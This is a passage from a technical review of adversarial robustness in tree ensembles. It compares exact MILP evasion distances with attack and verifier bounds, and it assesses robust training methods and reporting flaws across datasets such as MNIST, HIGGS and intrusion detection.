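A search within a fixed budget can fail to find any evasion, even when one exists. If each feature in the two-tree example can move by at most 1.2, a search that accepts only single changes that improve the score finds none, although (1, 1) is within the budget.

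If the search also accepted changes that leave the score the same, it could raise a to 1.2 and then flip the class by raising b. Random starts would also help. About 16% of the points in the box have a or b at 1 or more, and from any of these the search needs to change at most one feature, so a search with 20 random starts would succeed about 97% of the time. In a model where five features have to move together, far fewer starting points would be this useful.

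The certified rates for intrusion detectors show how much two of Zaro's one-feature searches missed. The first, modelled on an attack called SimBA, tries only the two ends of each feature's allowed range. The second tries values on both sides of the model's thresholds, up to 24 per feature for each flow. At the larger budget of 0.5, the random forest's detection rates were:

| Method | Detection rate |
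|---|---|
| SimBA, five passes | 99.7% |
| Search around thresholds | 99.3% |
| MILP | 98.8% to 99.3% |

SimBA therefore evaded detection for about 0.3% of flows, although evasion was possible for between 0.7% and 1.2%. It probably missed more than half of the possible evasions, but there were so few of these that the detection rate barely changed. The search around thresholds may have found nearly all the possible evasions. These differences are too small to be certain about, because the searches and the MILP don't seem to have covered exactly the same flows.

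A highly robust model is an easy test for a budget search. If evasion is possible for only 1% of inputs, even a search that never succeeds gives a detection rate within one percentage point of the truth. The share of possible evasions that the search finds is a better measure.

### Lower bounds from cliques

For a given L-infinity budget, the verifier of Chen and colleagues builds a graph of the leaves that the attacker can reach. It connects two leaves from different trees if the boxes of inputs that lead to them overlap. A set of leaves that are all connected to one another is a clique. If a clique has one leaf from every tree, some input reaches all of its leaves, so the highest-scoring such clique shows whether evasion is possible.

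Finding that clique is as hard as the original problem, so the verifier computes an upper limit on its score instead. The simplest limit is the sum of the highest reachable leaf scores, one from each tree. If this sum doesn't cross the decision threshold, no evading example exists within the budget. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, since those leaves may be incompatible.

Take two trees that test whether a is at least 0.5:

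| | a < 0.5 | a ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree A | −1 | +2 |
| Tree B | −1 | −3 |
| Sum | −2 | −1 |

No input gets a positive score, but the best leaves of the two trees add up to 2 − 1 = +1. The verifier can correct this overestimate by merging the two trees and listing only compatible pairs of leaves. The best sum is then −1, which rules out evasion.

In a large model, the verifier merges groups of two to four trees and adds up the best values of the groups. It can then merge those groups into larger ones. Each level of merging tightens the limit but takes more time and memory. On a diabetes model with 20 trees, the lower bound reached r* after enough levels. On larger models, Chen and colleagues stopped after a few levels and used binary search to find the largest radius they could certify.

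The table gives the average certified radius divided by the average r*.

| Dataset | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Covtype | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Diabetes | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| HIGGS | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Ijcnn1 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Webspam | 0.66 | 0.73 |

With ratios from 0.66 to 1.00, these bounds are far tighter than those of the linear relaxation, which never exceeded about a third of r*. The verifier is also much faster than the MILP. On HIGGS, it took 1.3 seconds per input, while the MILP took over an hour.

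The results don't carry over to other distances. Zhang and colleagues also list L1 lower bounds from this method and a later extension to other norms. For the standard models, the ratio was 0.99 on breast cancer but only 0.15 on HIGGS and 0.06 on MNIST. One likely reason is that an L-infinity budget is a box, which suits the method, whereas an L1 budget limits total change across all features.

### Veritas and its different objective

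Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, search the same graph more selectively. Their program, Veritas, looks for the input with the highest score within a fixed box. It chooses one leaf per tree in turn, always continuing with the partial choice that has the highest estimated total. The estimate adds the values of the leaves chosen so far to the highest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree. It never underestimates the total that can be reached, so the first complete choice Veritas selects is optimal.

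If Veritas stops early, the best remaining total is still an upper limit on the score. It can find complete solutions sooner by giving less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees. Each such solution is a real input, so its score is a lower limit on the maximum.

These limits apply to the score, not the distance, so we can't simply divide the distance of a Veritas solution by r*. In the two-tree example with a budget of 2, Veritas would return an input with a ≥ 1.8 and b ≥ 1, because its score of +4 is the highest. The closest evading example, (1, 1), scores only +1.

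The difference is large on trained models. In the February 2024 preprint by Cascioli and colleagues, the MILP found evading examples for boosted MNIST models at an average distance of 0.008, while Veritas found them at 0.291. Veritas used nearly all of its 0.3 budget to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong class, so the 36-fold difference doesn't mean that it failed. The same happened on webspam, where its average distance was 0.039 with a budget of 0.04.

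A fair comparison requires running Veritas on a series of budgets. Devos and colleagues compared it with the clique method this way on a ten-class MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5. They ran 1,260 binary searches for the closest input with a chosen wrong label, allowing each method ten seconds per step. Veritas certified a larger distance in 15.5% of the searches and the same distance in the rest. It reached the clique method's best bound on the score faster in 98% of the steps, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%.

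Veritas also proved its distance optimal in 99% of cases. Pixel values in this experiment were whole numbers, so finding an evading example at one distance and proving that none exists at a slightly smaller one could leave only one possible value for the minimum. Devos and colleagues didn't run the MILP, but they didn't need to in these cases, because the ratio is 1 whenever the upper and lower bounds meet.

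### Problems with the comparisons

Exact distances are a reliable standard only if the exact and faster methods are run on the same inputs. On the largest models, Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both averaged the MILP's results over 50 inputs and the faster methods' results over 500. For the same standard MNIST model, the average r* was 0.011 in Chen and colleagues' sample of 50 and 0.014 in Zhang and colleagues'.

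This difference is enough to change the conclusions. The clique method's ratio of 1.00 on MNIST is an average lower bound of 0.011 divided by an r* of 0.011. Zhang and colleagues got the same average lower bound, but with their r* of 0.014 the ratio is only 0.79. The leaf-tuple attack's ratio of 2.07 on MNIST would rise to about 2.6 with an r* of 0.011.

Averages can also differ between larger samples. For the robust ijcnn1 model, the leaf-tuple attack's average distance was 0.038 on 500 inputs and 0.025 on 5,000, while for the standard model it was 0.033 on 500 inputs. A reader who combined figures from different tables could therefore conclude that robust training either helped or did harm.

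**Rounding** also matters when distances are tiny. The leaf-tuple attack's ratio of 1.00 on HIGGS is 0.004 divided by 0.004, but each figure could be anything from 0.0035 to 0.0045 before rounding, so the true ratio of the averages could be almost 1.3.

**Averages hide bad cases.** The published ratios divide one average by another, which gives the most weight to inputs that are hard to evade. Here are three invented inputs:

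| Input | Attack's distance | Exact method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | r* = 0.01 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.19 | r* = 0.19 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | r* between 0.20 and 0.25 | 1.2 to 1.5 |

For the first two inputs, the attack's average is 0.12 and the average r* is 0.10, so the ratio of the averages is only 1.2, even though the attack made the most fragile input look five times as robust as it is. That error could matter more than all the others, since a real attacker would probably start with the easiest inputs.

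A time limit on each input can bias the results more than a limit on the whole run, because it removes the hardest inputs. In Cascioli and colleagues' preprint, a six-hour limit on the whole run meant that the MILP was not run on 94.3% of the inputs for a forest trained on prostate data. The inputs were a random sample, so this mainly made the sample smaller. But when the search could change only selected features and had one second per input, it ran out of time on 69.6% of the inputs for the HIGGS forest. Its average distance was 0.016, the same as for the full search, but this average covers only the minority of inputs that it solved in time.

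Dropping an unfinished input also wastes information. In the third row of the table, the solver's bounds show that the attack was between 20% and 50% above the optimum. Cascioli and colleagues say that the MILP's approximate solutions aren't useful in practice for this problem. A poor incumbent would give a wide range, but even a wide range shows that the case is unresolved.

**The largest models have no exact distances.** Ratios from smaller models are a poor substitute, since the leaf-tuple attack's ratio to the optimum varied from 1.00 to 2.15 even among models the MILP could solve. A certified radius works better if it is a reasonably tight lower bound on the optimal distance. Dividing the attack's distance by this radius gives an upper limit on the attack's ratio to the optimum. For the standard MNIST model, the limit is 2.6 under L-infinity, where the measured ratio is 2.07, but 26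 under L1, where the radius is much looser and the measured ratio is 1.65.

Recent work still uses black-box attacks to measure the robustness of tree ensembles. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests random forests and XGBoost models with ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump, whose perturbations on MNIST were 8.4 times the optimum. It also retrains the models on examples from Square Attack. On phishing data, retraining raised XGBoost's robustness score against Square Attack from 0.372 to 0.755. On network traffic, scores against the other two attacks also rose, by 0.045 and 0.081, which the paper takes as a sign of genuine hardening.

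That is better evidence than a test with only the attack used in training. However, all three attacks could have become less effective without r* increasing by as much. Solving the MILP for a random sample of inputs before and after retraining would show whether this happened, if the models are small enough.

### What a sound comparison reports

A sound comparison runs every method on the same random sample of inputs, with the same norm and the same limits on the attacker. It then reports:

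- the median and the worst ratio for individual inputs, and the share of inputs where the method reaches r*
- the number of inputs the exact solver couldn't finish, with the range of possible ratios for each
- for a fixed budget, the share of possible evasions that the attack finds
- the running time, the number of random starts, and what each method knows about the model

A small sample can miss rare failures. If an attack reaches r* on all 50 inputs in a random sample, it could still fail on up to about 6% of inputs overall, at 95% confidence. With 500 such inputs, this bound falls to about 0.6%.

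## What exact distances show about trained models

Exact distances show that ordinary training often produces tree ensembles that very small changes to an input can fool, and that other training methods can increase r* many times. They also show that one hardening method made a model easier to evade under three of the four norms.

### The 2016 comparison

Kantchelian and colleagues compared two tree ensembles with five other models on telling handwritten 2s from 6s. Each feature is one pixel and can vary independently, so every evading example is a possible image. They tuned each model directly on the 1,990 test images to get the best version of it, then measured distances for 100 test images that all the models classified correctly.

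| Model | Test error | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees, depth 4) | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest (80 trees) | 0.20% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Convex polytope machine | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network (three hidden layers) | 0.25% | upper bounds |
| Support vector machine (Gaussian kernel) | 0.25% | upper bounds |

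The convex polytope machine scores each class by the highest of 30 linear functions, which a mixed-integer program can represent easily.

The two tree ensembles were the easiest models to evade under all four norms. This weakness did not show in their accuracy. The boosted trees misclassified about five test images, while each logistic regression misclassified about 30.

The 2016 paper shows its distances only as box plots, but three later studies report averages for boosted models of the same size, trained on the same task. The average r* under L-infinity was 0.057, 0.061 and 0.064, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Changing each pixel by up to about 15 of the 255 steps between black and white is therefore enough to make the model classify a typical 2 as a 6.

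### How much of the ranking is proven

The solver found exact distances for the trees, the logistic regressions and the polytope machine, so the order of these five models on the 100 images is certain. It could not do this for the neural network or the support vector machine, so Kantchelian and colleagues attacked those two with gradient descent and, under L0, with a search that changed one pixel at a time. These attacks give only upper bounds on the distances, so both models may be less robust than they look.

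The support vector machine's first place and the claim that boosted trees are easier to evade than neural networks are therefore both unproven. A stronger attack could in principle evade the neural network with smaller changes than the trees require. The finding that the trees are easy to evade does not depend on this comparison.

Zaro found the opposite order among intrusion detectors, where the attacker controlled only about half the features. There the bounds do prove the ranking, because at the larger budget attacks cut the two neural detectors' rates to 18.7% and 66.7%, while the solver guaranteed a rate of at least 98.8% for both tree ensembles.

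The 2016 ranking also covers one task and one trained model of each kind. Other ways of training tree ensembles give much larger distances on the same images, so the ranking doesn't show that tree ensembles are inherently fragile.

### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues tried to harden the boosted model by training it on evading examples, a method they call adversarial boosting. Each round works as follows:

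1. For each of the 11,876 training images, a fast heuristic changes up to 28 pixels to push the current model's score as far as possible towards the wrong class.
2. The changed images join the originals, with their correct labels.
3. The next tree is trained on this doubled set.

The limit of 28 pixels is the length of the image's diagonal, and changing so few pixels does not make a 2 look like a 6 to a person. After 1,000 rounds the model had seen more than 11 million changed images, though never more than 24,000 images at once. The trees needed a depth of 6 instead of 4 to reach an acceptable error rate. The final test error was 0.20%, slightly lower than the original model's.

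The hardened model had larger measured L0 distances than every other model, but smaller L1, L2 and L-infinity distances than the original model. The solver could not finish on the hardened model, so all its distances are upper bounds. The losses under L1, L2 and L-infinity are therefore certain, but the L0 gain is uncertain because the true L0 distances may be smaller than those measured.

The paper's introduction describes the hardened model as "significantly harder to evade" without naming a norm. This is misleading because an attacker who can change many pixels slightly would find the hardened model easier to fool than the original.

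*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* suggests one reason for the failure. Boosting never revises earlier trees, so the first few, which were trained on almost no evading examples, stay in the final model as weak points. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same early trees did not prevent the apparent gain under L0. Another likely cause is that the training examples contained large changes to a few pixels, so the model was not trained on small changes to many.

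### Robust training judged by r*

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* changes how every tree chooses its splits. For a radius ε, any training example within ε of a candidate threshold could cross it. The method scores each candidate split under four arrangements of these examples (none cross, all go left, all go right, or all swap sides) and keeps the worst score. It then chooses the split whose worst score is best. If an attacker can push every example across the threshold of a split that classifies 80% of them correctly, the method may instead choose a split that classifies 70% correctly.

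With the same number of trees, depth and learning rate as in 2016, this method raised the average L-infinity r* for 2s and 6s from 0.064 to 0.315. The paper also reports gains under L1 and L2. The next table gives the average L-infinity distances that Chen and colleagues computed for nine datasets, with the accuracy of each model.

| Dataset | Training radius ε | r*, standard | r*, robust | Increase | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, robust |
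|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.011 | 0.264 | 24× | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Webspam | 0.05 | 0.00076 | 0.015 | 20× | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.091 | 6.5× | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 0.057 | 0.313 | 5.5× | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | 0.0028 | 0.0084 | 3.0× | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.112 | 2.3× | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.400 | 1.9× | 96.4% | 97.8% |
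| Covtype | 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 1.6× | 87.7% | 84.7% |
| Ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 1.2× | 98.0% | 95.9% |

On MNIST, the average change needed per pixel rose from about three grey levels to 67, with no loss of accuracy. Webspam gained almost as much in relative terms, but the robust model's distance is still only 0.015 because the standard model was so fragile. On ijcnn1, the method barely improved robustness and doubled the error rate, from 2.0% to 4.1%.

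The training radius ε is a poor predictor of a model's robustness. The average r* exceeded ε on only two of the nine datasets, breast cancer and MNIST 2 vs. 6. On covtype, a model trained to resist changes of 0.2 had an average r* of 0.046. One reason is that the training method protects each split separately, while an attacker can cross thresholds in many trees at once.

### A large r* can come from a useless model

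A model that gives every input the same class has no evading examples, so distances mean little without a measure of how well the model classifies.

Chen, Wang and colleagues came close to this extreme with a random forest for ijcnn1. Their training method raised the average r* from 0.028 to 0.111, the largest of their gains over the older robust method. But accuracy fell from 97.9% to 92.3%, and always predicting the more common class would have scored 90.5%. The forest seldom predicted the rarer class, which probably explains much of its apparent robustness. They acknowledge this limitation.

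Their method otherwise refines the four-arrangement rule. It goes through the examples that could cross a threshold and puts each on whichever side makes the split worse. It found a worse case than the older rule in 88% to 99.7% of splits, depending on the dataset, so the trees trained against a stronger attacker. The resulting r* was 1.06 to 1.42 times the older method's for boosted models and 1.11 to 2.07 times for forests.

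The forest results are the fairer comparison because both methods used the same training radius. For the boosted models, Chen, Wang and colleagues tuned the radius for their own method but kept the published radius for the other method.

### Training against an attacker's costs

The same method can use a different radius for each feature and direction, so that training allows larger changes where the attacker can make them more easily. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained 19 such models to detect spam links on Twitter and used the MILP to find the minimal evasion of each. The table shows two of these models, an ordinary model, and three trained with the older L-infinity method. The cost column uses their schedule with weights of 1, 2, 4 and infinity.

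| Model | Accuracy | False alarms | Average cost of evasion | Average L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 | 0.046 |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 | 0.079 |
| Cost-aware, M2 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 | 0.043 |
| Cost-aware, M6 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 | 0.049 |

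Evading M2 cost 10.6 times as much as evading the ordinary model. But the ordinary model had 30 trees of depth up to 8, while the others had 150 trees of depth up to 24, so some of the difference may come from size. M2 also blocked about 2,900 of the 71,070 harmless links in the test set, compared with about 630 for the ordinary model.

Two of the L-infinity models had even higher evasion costs than M2, although their training did not take those costs into account, but they also raised many more false alarms. The best evidence for cost-aware training is M6, which beats the first L-infinity model in every column. However, M6 is one of 19 attempts and the L-infinity model is one of three, so M6 had a better chance of a lucky result.

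Training a model to resist a stronger attacker sometimes made it easier to evade, and this became clear only when the finished model was measured. Across the five models in M2's family, the changes allowed to the attacker in training grew fourfold, while the average distance to evasion rose from 0.099 to 0.106 and then fell to 0.034.

### Exact checks at a fixed budget

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compared eight training methods by robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly when an attacker can make any change within a small L-infinity budget. It tuned each method for both ordinary and robust accuracy. The table gives the median ordinary accuracy, then median robust accuracy, for five of the methods.

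| Method | Card fraud | Ionosphere | Adult (census) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77%, 10% | 92%, 83% | 85%, 84% |
| Groot forest | 77%, 76% | 94%, 92% | 85%, 84% |
| Ordinary boosting | 76%, 3% | 85%, 80% | 81%, 81% |
| Robust Trees | 74%, 41% | 91%, 80% | 85%, 85% |
| Robust Boost | 78%, 78% | 92%, 90% | 85%, 85% |

Groot builds forests by choosing the optimal split against an attacker at each node, and Robust Boost changes the boosting objective. Robust Trees is the boosted version of the 2019 method with four arrangements.

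On the fraud data, a perturbation budget of only 0.00015 ruined the ordinary models' performance, while Groot's barely fell. On the census data, the ordinary forest was already about as robust as the other models, so robust training could add little. A method's benefit on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its benefit on another.

Transferring a result between two models of the same kind can also be risky. Each budget in the study was chosen so that about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct answers could be overturned, but the ordinary forests in the later fraud comparison lost 87% of theirs at the same budget.

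In the study's fraud results, Robust Trees raised the robust accuracy of boosted models from 3% to 41%, though it did much worse than Groot and Robust Boost. This suggests that the method helped somewhat, although the study concludes that it brought no improvement and that the reason is unclear.

### Other trees and abrupt reversals

Models with similar accuracy can be fooled by different changes. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies sparse decision trees that are nearly as accurate as the best one. It lists the changes that fool the best tree and tests them on the others. The trees whose predictions differ most from the best tree's resist these changes best. They are not necessarily more robust in the sense of r*, because each may have evading examples of its own that are just as close.

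The program can also search for strange behaviour without starting from a given input. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) look for places where a model's output drops and recovers, or rises and falls back, as a single feature increases slightly. They use three copies of the 2016 variables, one for each point of the reversal, and require the middle point to have a different class from the outer two. Each outer point is then an evading example for the middle point, differing from it in only one feature.

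In one case, a breast-cancer model's predicted risk of malignancy fell sharply and then jumped back as the number of concave points on cell outlines increased slightly. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

A nearby evading example is not always a fault in this sense. For an ijcnn1 model, a verifier found a change of class near 258 of about 2,200 test inputs. Near 35 of these inputs, the training data contained both classes, so a decision boundary belonged there. Near another 137, all the training examples had the same class, which makes the change harder to justify. The other 86 had too few training examples nearby to tell. A separate search around the test inputs found only 34 reversals.

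Chandra and colleagues also searched 15 models for the most abrupt reversal in each. The solver finished on ten within 5,000 seconds. For the other five, it returned the most abrupt reversal it had found, but a more abrupt one may exist.
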